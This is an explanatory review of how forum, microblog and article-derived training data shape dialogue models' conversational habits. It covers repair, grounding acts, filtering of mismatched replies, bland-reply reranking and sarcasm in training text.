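A dialogue model picks up the conversational habits in its training text. Some of the habits people rely on most are rare in comment threads, and some hardly ever occur in dialogues made from articles.

### The features of ordinary talk

Many turns in conversation come in what are called adjacency pairs. *When Handwriting Goes Social* (Purohit, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who chat by handwriting on a shared screen, describes these as two turns by different speakers, where the first calls for a particular kind of response. For example, a question calls for an answer, and an invitation calls for an acceptance or a refusal.

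People also correct misunderstandings as they talk, which linguists call repair. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) divides a repair into a trouble source, an initiation and a completion. Suppose Ana says, "Put it on the table," Ben asks, "The kitchen table?" and Ana replies, "No, the one outside." Ana's first turn is the trouble source, Ben's question initiates the repair, and her reply completes it. If Ben had instead said he would clear a space in the kitchen, Ana could have noticed the mistake and corrected it herself.

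Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites a 2015 finding by Mark Dingemanse and colleagues that repair occurs about once every 1.4 minutes. At that rate, the average Switchboard call, which lasts six and a half minutes, would contain four or five repairs.

Listeners also use continuers such as "uh-huh", which show that they have followed so far and expect the speaker to go on. In person, they can nod instead.

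All these habits help people establish common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three acts that build it. A clarification question checks what the other person meant. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding. A follow-up question asks for more about something already understood. Putting "OK" in front of a question helps distinguish follow-ups from clarifications. "OK, how old is the chain?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up, while "OK, do you mean the bicycle chain?" sounds odd, so it is probably a clarification.

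How often people use these acts depends on what they are doing. In written one-to-one English lessons, about 17% of the teachers' messages were only acknowledgments, 12% asked a follow-up question and 4% asked for clarification. For people giving emotional support, the figures were 13%, 28% and 3%. People trying to persuade a stranger to donate to charity hardly ever asked for clarification.

*How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (Doğruöz and Skantze, 2022) includes a chat in which one person teaches another to make lentil soup. The learner responds to the steps with "Two cups, noted!", "Ok", "Noted!" and "Got it!", then asks how much tomato paste to use. The teacher can tell from the short replies when to continue, and the question prompts the teacher for an amount they had forgotten to give.

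Common cleaning rules would remove much of this exchange. The nine-character minimum that Henderson and colleagues applied to Reddit rejects three of the four short replies. It also rejects the teacher's next step after each of them, because the message it answers is too short. Even a forum with plenty of listening signals would therefore lose many of them before training.

### Four kinds of source compared

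| Source | Turns per dialogue | Length of a turn | Typical acts | Audience | Largely missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum threads | Mostly under 3 | About 44 words in political threads | Opinion, anecdote, advice, argument, jokes | Anyone who opens the thread | Continuers, completed repairs, a constant partner |
| Microblog replies | 2.2 in a Chinese sample | Short, often with a fixed limit | Reactions, remarks, jokes | Followers and strangers | Continuers, completed repairs, long explanations |
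| Question-and-answer sites | Often one question and one answer | Often a paragraph or more | Questions, solutions, corrections | The asker and later visitors | Small talk, feelings, step-by-step exchange |
| Dialogue made from articles | About 10 in WikiDialog | One question or one sentence | Factual questions and statements | The article's readers | Misunderstanding, disagreement, reactions |
| One-to-one written chat, for comparison | 20 to 92 | – | Depends on the task | One partner | Tone of voice, overlapping speech |

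Entries without numbers describe the usual format of each source. The turn counts for forums and microblogs come from Wen and colleagues. The last row gives the median lengths of the lessons, support chats and persuasion chats that Shaikh and colleagues studied.

Short dialogues leave little room to repair a misunderstanding. Ana and Ben need three turns to settle which table she meant, and Ben uses the answer in a fourth. A dialogue with only a post and one reply can include a request for clarification but not the response, so a model trained on it gets no example of how the question helped.

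Joining short exchanges, as Re3Dial does, makes dialogues longer but doesn't add this kind of repair. The people in the second exchange were not answering those in the first, so they could not clear up a misunderstanding with them.

Forum threads also differ from ordinary talk in what keeps them going. *Find The Conversation Killers* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared political Reddit threads from 2007 to 2009 with film dialogue. Reddit posts averaged about 44 words and film lines about 13, if the two column headings in the paper's table are switched, as the paper's other figures suggest. Long or negative lines were more likely to end a conversation in films, but on Reddit long or negative posts were more likely to get a reply, and positive posts tended to come last.

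Jiao and colleagues offer two explanations: an attack in a political argument often provokes another, and someone who gets a good answer often thanks the writer and leaves. They report only the direction of these relationships, and political threads are probably more heated than most. But where the pattern holds, a corpus contains more replies to hostile messages than to friendly ones. Splitting threads into root-to-leaf paths can strengthen the effect, since it repeats any comment that starts several branches.

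In dialogue made from articles, by contrast, the reader seldom misunderstands anything or wants something the writer does not provide, because the inpainter is given the writer's next sentence before it generates the reader's question. The imagined reader is also unlikely to say "uh-huh", because the inpainter is trained to fill each gap with a question.

People also leave out continuers when they recreate dialogue. *What dialog is absent from constructed dialog?* compares the speech people quote when telling stories with ordinary turns in the British National Corpus, and finds significantly fewer continuers in the quoted speech. The study did not examine crowdsourced or synthetic dialogue, but it suggests one reason why dialogue composed after the fact can sound plausible and still omit what listeners contribute.

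### Writing for onlookers

A forum comment answers one person, but many others read it. Suppose someone writes that their mother has gone into hospital. A friend replying in private might ask how she is or write "Oh no." Someone replying in public might tell a similar story, give advice useful to other readers, or joke to amuse them. Readers who agree with a comment can vote instead of replying, so their agreement adds no turn to the corpus.

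This is why Rashkin and colleagues avoided social media when they collected EmpatheticDialogues. The dataset is fairly small, but fine-tuning on it made the replies of models pretrained on Reddit more empathetic, according to people who rated the replies for empathy, relevance and fluency on five-point scales.

The result fits the argument about audiences but does not isolate the effect of an audience. The test conversations came from the same collection as the fine-tuning data, so the models had also been trained on the same subjects and format. The paid workers were strangers following instructions, which is very different from confiding in a friend. A more direct test would compare public and private replies to the same message.

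Public writing also separates the writer from the reader's reactions. Purohit and colleagues found that people who could watch each other's handwriting appear needed fewer repairs than people in ordinary text chat. A forum writer gets no feedback until the whole comment is posted, and may never return to it.

### Small talk and other speech events

A speech event is a type of conversation with a recognisable purpose, such as gossiping, making plans or breaking bad news. Doğruöz and Skantze used a list of 39 such events, which two earlier researchers had drawn from 903 diary entries by 48 students, to classify chats from Meena's evaluation. Participants in that evaluation were not told what to discuss.

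Both annotators labelled 44 of 50 chats with Meena as mainly small talk. They gave the same label to 49 of 50 chats between two people, so the model did not cause the narrow range. Strangers mostly make small talk when researchers ask them to chat about anything. Meena's good scores for sensible and specific replies are therefore little evidence of how well it would do at persuasion, complaints or giving instructions.

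Doğruöz and Skantze next had one tester attempt 16 kinds of speech event with Blender and with another person. Ten judges compared the transcripts, five for each pair, on a scale from −3 for a strong preference for Blender to 3 for a strong preference for the human. When judges were asked which partner they would choose for a long conversation, their median score was 2 or 3 for every event except persuasion, where it was 0. In Blender's original evaluation, judges had preferred it to a human in 49% of comparisons.

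In the soup lesson, Blender treated an instruction as a subject for small talk. When the tester gave the first instruction, two cups of lentils, Blender replied that it had never had lentil soup and should try it sometime. Doğruöz and Skantze suggest that the training data may consist mostly of small talk, or that the model may forget the purpose of a conversation after a few turns. Forgetting can't explain this mistake, because Blender's remark came immediately after the instruction.

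The pilot study is too small to be conclusive. It had one tester, who knew which partner was the chatbot and had one conversation with each partner per event. The judges also preferred the human in small talk, with a median of 3, so the results don't show that Blender was good at small talk and weak only elsewhere.

### What forums supply

The same study shows why forum data is useful. If nearly all unguided chats between strangers are small talk, a corpus of them will contain few arguments about politics, disputes with landlords or accounts of a failed repair job. Reddit has subreddits devoted to these topics. People write there because they have something to say, unlike paid workers, who are given a task.

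Anecdotes and opinions can be an advantage in a conversational model, though they made forum threads unsuitable for Dai and colleagues. Annotators found Huryn and colleagues' rebuilt Reddit dialogues more engaging than those in two of the three staged datasets.

Current models also tend to leave out disagreement and personal experience. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) compares language models' discussions of how to label research data with findings about people doing the same work. The models reasoned in an orderly way and softened their disagreements. Unlike people, they did not challenge evidence with questions, share personal experiences, complain, or use sarcasm. The lack of complaints is welcome, since they can derail a discussion, but a model that never questions the evidence isn't much help.

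Blender's results hint that training on forum comments may help with particular kinds of conversation. Its median coherence rating came closest to the human's in persuasion and gossip, which are both common on Reddit. But conflict is common there too, and the judges strongly preferred the human in the conversation about a conflict. Forums may contain plenty of disagreement without showing a model how two people who must keep living or working together resolve it.

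### How often models check understanding

In a 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues tested whether models use clarification questions, acknowledgements and follow-up questions as people do. They took 100 conversations from each of their three collections and paused each conversation before every turn by the teacher, supporter or persuader. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, received the conversation so far and wrote the next turn. GPT-4 then labelled both the human and the generated turns.

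On average, the model's turns were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of the three acts. In emotional support, the model asked follow-up questions in 11% of turns, compared with 28% for people, and it never asked for clarification. But the gap depended on the task. In language lessons, both the model and the teachers asked follow-up questions in about 12% of turns.

The model also used these acts at different moments than people did. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance. For follow-up questions in emotional support, kappa was 0.12 between the model and the human supporter, and 0.36 between people in a similar comparison. People often choose different moments to ask, so perfect agreement would not be a sensible target.

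*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. It reports that the assistants were a third as likely as humans to ask for clarification (2% of turns against 6%), but the humans in that comparison are the users, who have a different role. In MultiWOZ, where people play the assistant and handle bookings, the human assistants also asked for clarification in 2% of turns, although booking a train probably leaves less to clarify than the open-ended requests in the logs. The figures therefore don't show that a person in the assistant's place would have asked more often.

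The users' later turns are better evidence of trouble. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% in MultiWOZ. The AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Trouble also tended to persist. In the ChatGPT logs, users corrected or restated something in 12% of their first turns, but in 30% of turns that followed a correction or restatement.

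The 2025 study found that assistants acknowledge too much, while the 2023 study found that models acknowledge too little, but the studies defined acknowledgment differently. The 2023 study counted only messages that did nothing except acknowledge. The 2025 study also counted a sentence such as "I can help you write a story" at the start of a longer answer. An assistant can thus say it has understood and act on a wrong guess in the same message, before the user can correct it.

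The same researchers built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening requests from the ChatGPT logs. Some requests call for a clarification or follow-up question, and others call for a direct answer. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They nearly always answered at once, so they behaved correctly on 96% of the requests that needed no question but on only about 2% of the others.

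RIFTS probably exaggerates the problem. Its categories depend on a program that predicts how the user will continue. That program did only modestly better than chance, although the researchers kept only its most confident correct predictions. One request labeled as needing clarification is a question about what causes tailbone pain, but a list of common causes would be a reasonable first answer.

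More recent models still lag behind people in at least one setting. In *Communicating about Space* (2026), two partners with different views of the same scene combine what they see through conversation. The study reports that models, including Gemini 3 Pro, corrected mistakes in their shared reasoning far less often than pairs of people did. Longer conversations did not necessarily lead to better answers. Another AI model judged the transcripts and counted any correction of faulty reasoning as repair, which is broader than the linguists' definition.

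### Missing examples or discouraged questions

A model may fail to check understanding because it has seen few examples of doing so, or because later training has discouraged it. Shaikh and colleagues tried to separate the effects of two stages of later training in an open model, Mistral 7B. They first fine-tuned it on synthetic dialogues, then used preference training, which makes the answers a judge preferred more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They retested the model on emotional support at ten points in each stage.

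Fine-tuning had no clear effect on how well the model's timing matched people's, but the match got worse for all three acts during preference training. This may be because questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred answers in the training data and 18.4% of the rejected ones. A judge who reads a single answer may see a question as a failure to help, even if it would have led to a better answer two turns later.

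During preference training, follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of turns, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19% and clarification questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. The training more clearly harmed the timing of these acts. It cannot fully explain the shortage of clarification questions, which were already far below the human rate of 3% before it began.

The fine-tuning data may have contributed to the shortage, since only 12% of its dialogues contained any question from the assistant. Pretraining may also contribute. Shaikh and colleagues cite research showing that models tend to follow instructions even without training to do so, probably because web text contains many instructional articles. The writer of an article has to give an answer without knowing who will read it, and a model trained on many such articles gets practice at doing the same.

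Forum threads could in principle teach a model to ask a question before giving advice. In the bicycle thread, the first useful reply asks how old the chain is, and the advice to replace it comes only after the answer. But neither study varied the amount of forum text or web articles in pretraining while keeping later training the same, so how much of the problem comes from these sources has not been measured.

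Telling a model to ask more questions has limited benefit. When the 2023 study added such instructions, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional-support turns, compared with 28% for human supporters. Its agreement with people on timing rose from 0.12 to 0.26, still below the human level. The few clarification questions it asked matched the supporters' choices slightly less well than chance.

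Deciding when to ask is harder. The 2025 study used a prediction program to decide when a small Llama model should clarify or follow up, and the model's score on RIFTS rose to 54%. The same kind of program had selected the test requests, which gave this method an advantage. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) proposes asking only when the answer would change the result. If a customer asks the price of "the blue jacket" and the shop has two, asking which one is useful only if their prices differ.

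*Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that clarifying questions may also make users feel understood and so less inclined to check the answer. The customer might confirm which jacket they meant and still get the wrong price.

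## Replies that do not fit their context

Mismatched replies usually respond to something that the conversion to training data left out, such as a linked page or a picture. For example, someone posts a photo of shelves under the title "Finally finished!" and another user replies, "That top shelf will sag." The training pair includes the title and the reply but not the photo.

A length limit may also have cut off an earlier comment that the reply depends on. Suppose Ana mentions a nut allergy in a thread. Twenty comments later, Ben suggests trying the new bakery, and Ana replies, "Only if you drive me to hospital afterwards." If the stored context begins with Ben's suggestion, her reply looks absurd.

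Some replies depend on knowledge that was never in the thread. On the day a city closes its main bridge, one user asks how the drive home was and another answers, "I swam." In a cycling subreddit, a beginner asks how to stop a chain slipping, and a regular replies, "Feed it a banana," an old joke in that subreddit. Irony can also make a reply look mismatched, even when the context is complete. These replies are all sensible, but training on them gives a dialogue model practice at saying things with no visible connection to the context.

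Developers can sometimes restore the missing text. Qin and colleagues gave their model the web page under discussion. They also gave more weight in training to replies that shared more wording with the page. With this weighting, 3.4% of the model's content words came from the page and not from the conversation, up from 2.4%. The figure for real Reddit replies was 2.9%. People seldom repeat the page they are discussing, so overlap with it is only a rough sign that a reply depends on it.

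### How common the problem is

Li, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Context Dependent Messages in a Conversational Environment*, measured how often a message needs the turn before it. Three judges decided whether someone could answer each of 1,000 messages from Twitter and 1,000 from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, without the previous turn. "Why do you think so?" needs that turn, while "What time is it now?" does not. By majority vote, 44% of the Twitter messages and 41% of the Weibo messages needed it. In a second round with new samples, the figures were 46% and 49%. Cutting the context to a single message would therefore make almost half of these exchanges hard to follow. But the messages were only a few words long, and longer Reddit comments probably need the previous turn less often.

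The best-known rate of mismatched pairs comes from Akama, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Filtering Noisy Dialogue Corpora by Connectivity and Content Relatedness*. Five people rated 100 pairs of consecutive lines from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles, from 1 to 5 for how acceptable they were as dialogue. A quarter of the ratings were 1 or 2, and almost half were 4 or 5. The raters often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

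Mismatched replies are probably less common in forum comments than in subtitles, because Reddit records which comment each reply answers and subtitle files don't. In Henderson and colleagues' reply-selection test, models also matched replies to messages much more accurately on Reddit than on subtitles.

In *A Large-Scale Chinese Short-Text Conversation Dataset*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2020) collected 79 million conversations from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and kept 6.8 million (8.6%) for the strict version of their dataset, LCCC. They removed irrelevant replies, but also swearing, advertisements, people's names and emoji, and they don't report how many conversations they dropped because the reply was irrelevant.

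### Scoring a pair by its phrases and topic

Akama and colleagues wanted to find mismatched replies without paying people to label them. They reviewed the instructions earlier researchers had given human judges and found that most covered whether the reply connects to the message and whether both concern the same topic. Their filter scores each message and reply pair separately on these two criteria.

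The connectivity score looks for phrases that often occur together across a message and its reply, such as "where is" in a question and "at" in the answer. Akama and colleagues found these with software built for machine translation, which learns which phrases in one language correspond to which in another. They treated messages as one language and replies as the other. After dropping pairs of identical phrases and pairs that occurred fewer than 200 times, they had 68,891 key phrase pairs. For a message x and a reply y, the score is

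$$S_C(x,y) = \sum_{(f,e)} \max(\mathrm{nPMI}(f,e),\,0)\cdot\frac{|f|}{|x|}\cdot\frac{|e|}{|y|}$$

The sum covers every key phrase pair with f in the message and e in the reply, and the bars count words. The term nPMI, normalised pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often the two phrases occur together than chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{nPMI}(f,e) = \frac{\log \frac{p(f,e)}{p(f)\,p(e)}}{-\log p(f,e)}$$

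It is 0 if the two phrases occur together at the chance rate and 1 if neither ever occurs without the other. The two fractions give more weight to phrases that make up more of the message and the reply.

For relatedness, the program turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, by averaging the vectors of its words with less weight on common ones. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero:

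$$S_R(x,y) = \max(\cos(v(x), v(y)),\,0)$$

The final score is a weighted sum,

$$S_{C+R}(x,y) = \alpha S_C(x,y) + \beta S_R(x,y)$$

where α is 1 divided by the average connectivity score in the corpus and β is 1 divided by the average relatedness score. The average pair therefore gets 1 for each part and 2 in total.

For example, the phrase "where is" in the question "Where is my bike?" matches "at" in the reply "At the repair shop." The first phrase is two of the question's four words, and the second is one of the reply's four. If their nPMI is 0.4 and no other key phrases match, connectivity is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the corpus averages are 0.02 for connectivity and 0.15 for cosine, and this pair's cosine is 0.3, the pair scores 0.05/0.02 + 0.3/0.15 = 4.5, well above average. The reply "Congratulations on the wedding!" contains no matching phrase, so it scores 0 if its cosine with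 the question is negative.

In the paper's examples, the program gives a score of 11.7 to "what do you want me to do?" followed by "We want you to kick her off the team", a pair that human raters gave a perfect 5. It gives only 1.4 to "What happened to your hand?" followed by "Just a scratch", which people rated 4.8, because it has no means of linking scratches to hands.

### How well the scores match human judgment

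Akama and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 200 new pairs. The rank correlation was 0.38 for the combined score, 0.30 for relatedness alone and 0.20 for connectivity alone. A leading filter for translation data also reached 0.30. On Japanese subtitles, the combined score's correlation was only 0.25, but that was still the highest of the methods tested.

A correlation of 0.38 is modest. The filter's errors are mostly low scores for good pairs, and it rarely gives a bad pair a high score. Of the 200 pairs, 77 had an average human rating of at least 4, and 27 of these fell in the lower-scoring half. Discarding that half would lose about a third of the clearly good pairs but raise their share of the data from 39% to 50%. Some of the lost pairs contained words missing from the program's vocabulary, such as "Spinosaurus". Others made sense only to someone who could imagine the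 situation.

The effect on trained models was larger than one might expect from these numbers. Akama and colleagues trained one model on all 79 million English pairs and others on the 40 million pairs that each filter ranked highest. Five people then rated each model's replies to 100 messages. A reply counts as acceptable in the table if its average rating was at least 3.

| Training data | Acceptable replies | Average rating | Different two-word sequences in the replies |
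|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 62% | 3.37 | 238 |
| Best half by combined score | 85% | 3.73 | 853 |
| Best half by connectivity | 81% | 3.69 | 466 |
| Best half by relatedness | 80% | 3.76 | 662 |
| Best half by the translation filter | 68% | 3.43 | 478 |
| Half left after removing generic messages | 75% | 3.56 | 329 |
| Half left after removing generic replies | 35% | 2.85 | 591 |

A gain of 23 points is too large to be chance with 100 messages, but the differences between the combined score and its two parts could be. Akama and colleagues did not train a model on a random half of the data, but the other filters kept the same number of pairs and gave weaker results, which suggests that the choice of pairs mattered. In the Japanese experiment, which removed only 10% of the pairs, acceptable replies rose from 61% to 73%, a gain that is less certain with a test of this size.

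The filter rewards common phrases, but it did not make the model's language less varied. The model trained on filtered data used more than three times as many different two-word sequences as the one trained on unfiltered data, even though its replies were slightly shorter. The half of the data that the filter discarded was also no more varied than the half it kept. But these counts cover only words, so they would not show the loss of replies such as "Just a scratch", which rely on shared knowledge. A corpus without such replies gives a model fewer examples of how people leave things unsaid.

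### Labelling noise by hand

For LCCC, Wang and colleagues began with rules much like those for Reddit, plus blacklists of unwanted words, and then trained two BERT-based classifiers on human labels.

The first classifier learned from 100,000 conversations that annotators had marked as clean or noisy. A conversation was noisy if it broke one of the rules or if the reply was irrelevant, incomplete or badly written. In one irrelevant pair, someone says they nearly brushed their teeth with face wash, and the reply is that green is this year's fashionable colour. The annotators also rejected topics that would soon go out of date, such as a television series about to end, and replies that named a festival, place or time the post had not mentioned. The second classifier learned from 10,000 messages to recognise opening posts that make sense only with outside context, a problem that Akama and colleagues'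 filter does not address directly.

The classifiers agreed with the human labels 73.8% and 77.6% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues don't report how many test examples were noisy. If three quarters were, a program that labeled every example noisy would do about as well.

Human annotators can catch faults that phrase counts and word vectors miss, but the data then also reflects how strict they were. In Henderson and colleagues' example, a person who is asked about the weather replies that it doesn't feel like February. That reply would count as noise under LCCC's rule about unmentioned times. The blacklists also remove whole subjects, including some medicines. The remaining training data contains fewer of the details that people add to a conversation from their own lives.

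It is unclear how much this cleaning helped. Wang and colleagues trained models on the strict version of LCCC and on a larger version with looser thresholds and extra sources, then fine-tuned both on another Weibo dataset. Judges rated 69% of the first model's replies and 73% of the second's as fluent and relevant, compared with 66% for a model trained only on the fine-tuning dataset. These differences are small for 200 replies per model, and the model trained on the stricter version did not score higher. Wang and colleagues also did not train a model on the uncleaned 79 million conversations.

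### Why the likeliest reply is often bland

Bland replies have the opposite fault of fitting nearly every context. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on film subtitles and found that four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its output. Only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know". When asked "How old are you?", the model gave "I don't know" a higher probability than any age.

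A model can give vague replies even if most people in its training data give specific ones. Suppose someone asks, "What should I cook tonight?" In the training data, 95% of people name a dish, spread evenly over 50 dishes, and 5% say "I don't know". Each dish then has a probability of 1.9%, so a program that picks the most likely reply will output "I don't know" every time, even though the model has learned the probabilities correctly.

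Mismatched replies may also contribute to bland output. When a reply has nothing to do with its message, a model can learn from the pair only which replies are common overall. That would help explain why Akama and colleagues' filter, which did not target blandness, made the replies much more varied. Given the message "Because we want to keep him safe", the model trained on unfiltered data replied that it didn't know what the speaker was talking about, while the one trained on filtered data replied, "We need to get him out of here."

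### Choosing a reply that points back to the message

"I don't know" is a likely answer to many questions, but anyone who sees only the answer can't guess the question. "Lentil soup" gives much more away. Li, Galley and colleagues used this difference to choose among replies. Their criterion, maximum mutual information, subtracts a penalty for replies that are common everywhere. With S for the context and T for the reply,

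$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \left\{\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)\right\}$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Bayes' theorem gives p(T) = p(S) p(T | S) / p(S | T), and substituting this adds a term in log p(S). That term is the same for every candidate reply, so it can't affect the choice, and the criterion becomes

$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \left\{(1-\lambda)\log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T)\right\}$$

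The second term is high when the reply makes the original message easy to guess. Suppose the question about what to cook makes up one in 1,000 of the messages answered with "I don't know" and one in ten of those answered with "Lentil soup". With λ at 0.5 and natural logarithms, the scores are as follows.

| Reply | Probability of the reply given the question | Probability of the question given the reply | Score |
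|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.05 | 0.001 | −4.95 |
| "Lentil soup" | 0.019 | 0.1 | −3.13 |

The program picks the reply with the higher score, so it recommends soup. It can't calculate the probability of the message given the reply until the reply is complete. In practice, one model therefore generates a list of candidates, and another, trained to predict messages from replies, helps rerank them. The method can only pick from that list, so the result will be bland if every candidate is.

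On Twitter data, reranking raised the proportion of distinct two-word sequences from 10.7% to 27%. Judges also preferred the reranked replies, but Li, Galley and colleagues had told them to favour specific replies over generic ones. Counting different words also has a weakness, since a system that alternates between "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" is diverse without being informative, as *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) points out.

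Zhang and colleagues had DialoGPT generate 16 candidate replies, and a second model of the same size selected the one from which it could best predict the context. Three judges per comparison then chose between replies to 2,000 Reddit messages, and some of their votes were neutral.

| Comparison | More relevant | More informative | More human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranked against ordinary DialoGPT | 52% to 40% | 54% to 41% | 54% to 41% |
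| Ordinary DialoGPT against Reddit users | 45% to 47% | 45% to 51% | 45% to 50% |
| Reranked DialoGPT against Reddit users | 48% to 43% | 50% to 46% | 50% to 46% |

Judges thus slightly preferred the reranked model to real people, even when asked which reply a human had written. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the judges did not know Reddit's memes, which may partly explain this. One judge complained that "I was today years old when I realized this", a popular joke format, did not sound human. Length may also have helped the reranked model, since a longer reply has more room to be informative. On the larger test set from which these messages came, its replies averaged 17 words, compared with 13 for people and 12 for the ordinary model.

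A model that has learned from millions of users also tends to produce replies that many of them might say, which are easier for an outsider to follow than one community's jokes.

Zhang and colleagues also tried training the model directly to produce replies that made the context easy to predict. It learned to repeat the user's message, because a message is easiest to predict from a copy of itself.

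Removing generic replies from the training data can also make a model's replies worse. In Akama and colleagues' comparison, the filter against generic replies cut the share of acceptable replies from 62% to 35%, and the model's replies grew to an average of 18 words. DialoGPT's developers removed far less, about 1% of their data, and otherwise relied on reranking.

### Whether current models still need filtering

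The experiments with Akama and colleagues' filter used models trained from scratch on subtitles. Developers now usually start with a model that can already answer questions. Such models tolerate random mismatches surprisingly well. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) fine-tuned assistant models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on about 11,000 questions and answers. They replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the answers with answers to other questions.

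Average accuracy fell gradually from about 80% to zero as the share of swapped answers rose. The models consistently gave irrelevant answers only when every training answer was irrelevant, and their grammar stayed nearly perfect throughout. Answers that were on topic but deliberately wrong did more harm when they made up a small share of the training data, and larger models learned to imitate them more readily. Swapped answers have little in common, so training on them probably doesn't make any particular wrong reply much more likely, whereas deliberately wrong answers follow a pattern that a model can learn. If the same holds for forum data, scattered mismatched replies matter less than a habit repeated across millions of comments, such as remarking on pictures the model can't see.

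Careful selection still brings some benefit in larger models. Li, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned two assistants with 8 billion parameters on Baize, a set of about 54,000 dialogues that a language model produced by chatting with itself. Their selection method resembles Akama and colleagues' filter. A small model rates whether each answer has the form the question calls for, such as steps for a repair problem. It also lists the things each answer names. The method takes the share of these that the user has already mentioned, which rewards staying on topic, and adds the share that the assistant has not named before, which penalises repetition.

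GPT-4o scored the results out of 10 on three tests of conversation. These are the figures for Llama 3.

| Fine-tuning data | MT-Eval | ConsistentChat | TopDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.04 | 8.11 | 7.12 |
| All dialogues | 8.09 | 8.42 | 6.61 |
| 10,000 chosen at random | 8.00 | 8.46 | 6.58 |
| 10,000 chosen by the method | 8.16 | 8.52 | 7.12 |

The selected dialogues beat the random ones on every test, but by less than 0.2 points on the first two. On TopDial, in which the assistant steers a conversation towards a goal, selection only prevented the damage that the full data caused. The other assistant, Qwen3, scored 7.71 on TopDial before fine-tuning and 7.32 after fine-tuning on the selected data. So for a capable model, it may be best to leave out a dataset altogether.

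Selection can also reduce variety if common kinds of request displace rare ones. Li, Zhang and Ye guard against this by sorting the dialogues into 1,000 groups by subject and choosing some from each group. Without the groups, Llama's replies on TopDial covered fewer of the people and things named in the reference answers.

Developers still filter conversational data, including real chats with assistants. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes filtering WildChat, a collection of such chats, to remove templated openings, pasted-in chat histories and conversations with only one user turn. *Advancing Multi-Party Dialogue Framework with Speaker-ware Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports manually removing samples from two datasets because they lacked enough context. Its list of "bad words" includes "okay", "hm" and "really", which listeners use to show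 they are following.

None of these studies compares large current models trained on filtered and unfiltered forum comments, so how much filtering helps such models is unknown. For pretraining, developers can avoid mismatched pairs without filtering by storing each Reddit comment as a separate document, as in Dolma.

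## Sarcasm, jokes and trolling

Some forum replies are not sincere. A sarcastic writer expects readers to notice the sarcasm, a joker wants to amuse them, and a troll wants to provoke or mislead them. Next-token training treats all these replies like sincere ones. It raises the probability of the words in each reply, given the message it answers, regardless of what the writer meant.

### Four answers to one question

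Suppose someone sincerely asks, "What should I put on my bike chain?" Three people answer "Chain oil" and one answers "Maple syrup". If the model gives the joke probability q and the sincere answer 1 − q, its average loss over the four replies is

$$L(q) = -\tfrac{3}{4}\ln(1-q) - \tfrac{1}{4}\ln q$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the model gives the joke a 25% chance (q = 0.25). If it gave the joke only a 1% chance, the loss would be 1.16. Training therefore pushes the model towards recommending syrup a quarter of the time.

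A program that always picks the most probable reply would still recommend oil here. But if the sincere answers vary enough, a joke that people repeat word for word can become the most probable reply, just as "I don't know" can.

The model can do better if something in the text separates the joke from the advice.

| Clue | Where it appears | How it can help |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | Before the reply, if developers keep it | Separates joking forums from serious ones |
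| Joking tone in earlier messages | Before the reply | Makes a joke more likely in that thread |
| A word such as "Obviously" | At the start of the reply | Makes a joke more likely once the word is there |
| The mark "/s" | After the reply | Identifies a joke that is already written |
| The writer's reputation or a private joke | Nowhere in the text | Cannot help |

Suppose the sincere answers come from a repair subreddit and the joke from a humour subreddit. If the subreddit's name appears before the question in the training text, the model can learn to recommend oil in one and syrup in the other, and the loss can fall to zero. The name helps because each subreddit has its own norms and patterns of language, as *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018) points out. If the context contains only the question, the model can't tell the two cases apart, and its loss can't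 fall below 0.56.

Reddit users often put "/s" at the end of a sarcastic comment, but a model generates text from left to right, so it must choose "Maple syrup" before it reaches the mark. If m stands for whether a reply is sincere or sarcastic, then

$$p(T \mid S) = \sum_m p(m \mid S)\, p(T \mid S, m)$$

A label placed before the reply lets the model learn p(T | S, m) separately for sincere and sarcastic replies, so a developer can then request sincere ones. A label placed after the reply teaches the model p(m | S, T), the probability that a finished reply is sarcastic, which helps it recognise sarcasm but not avoid it.

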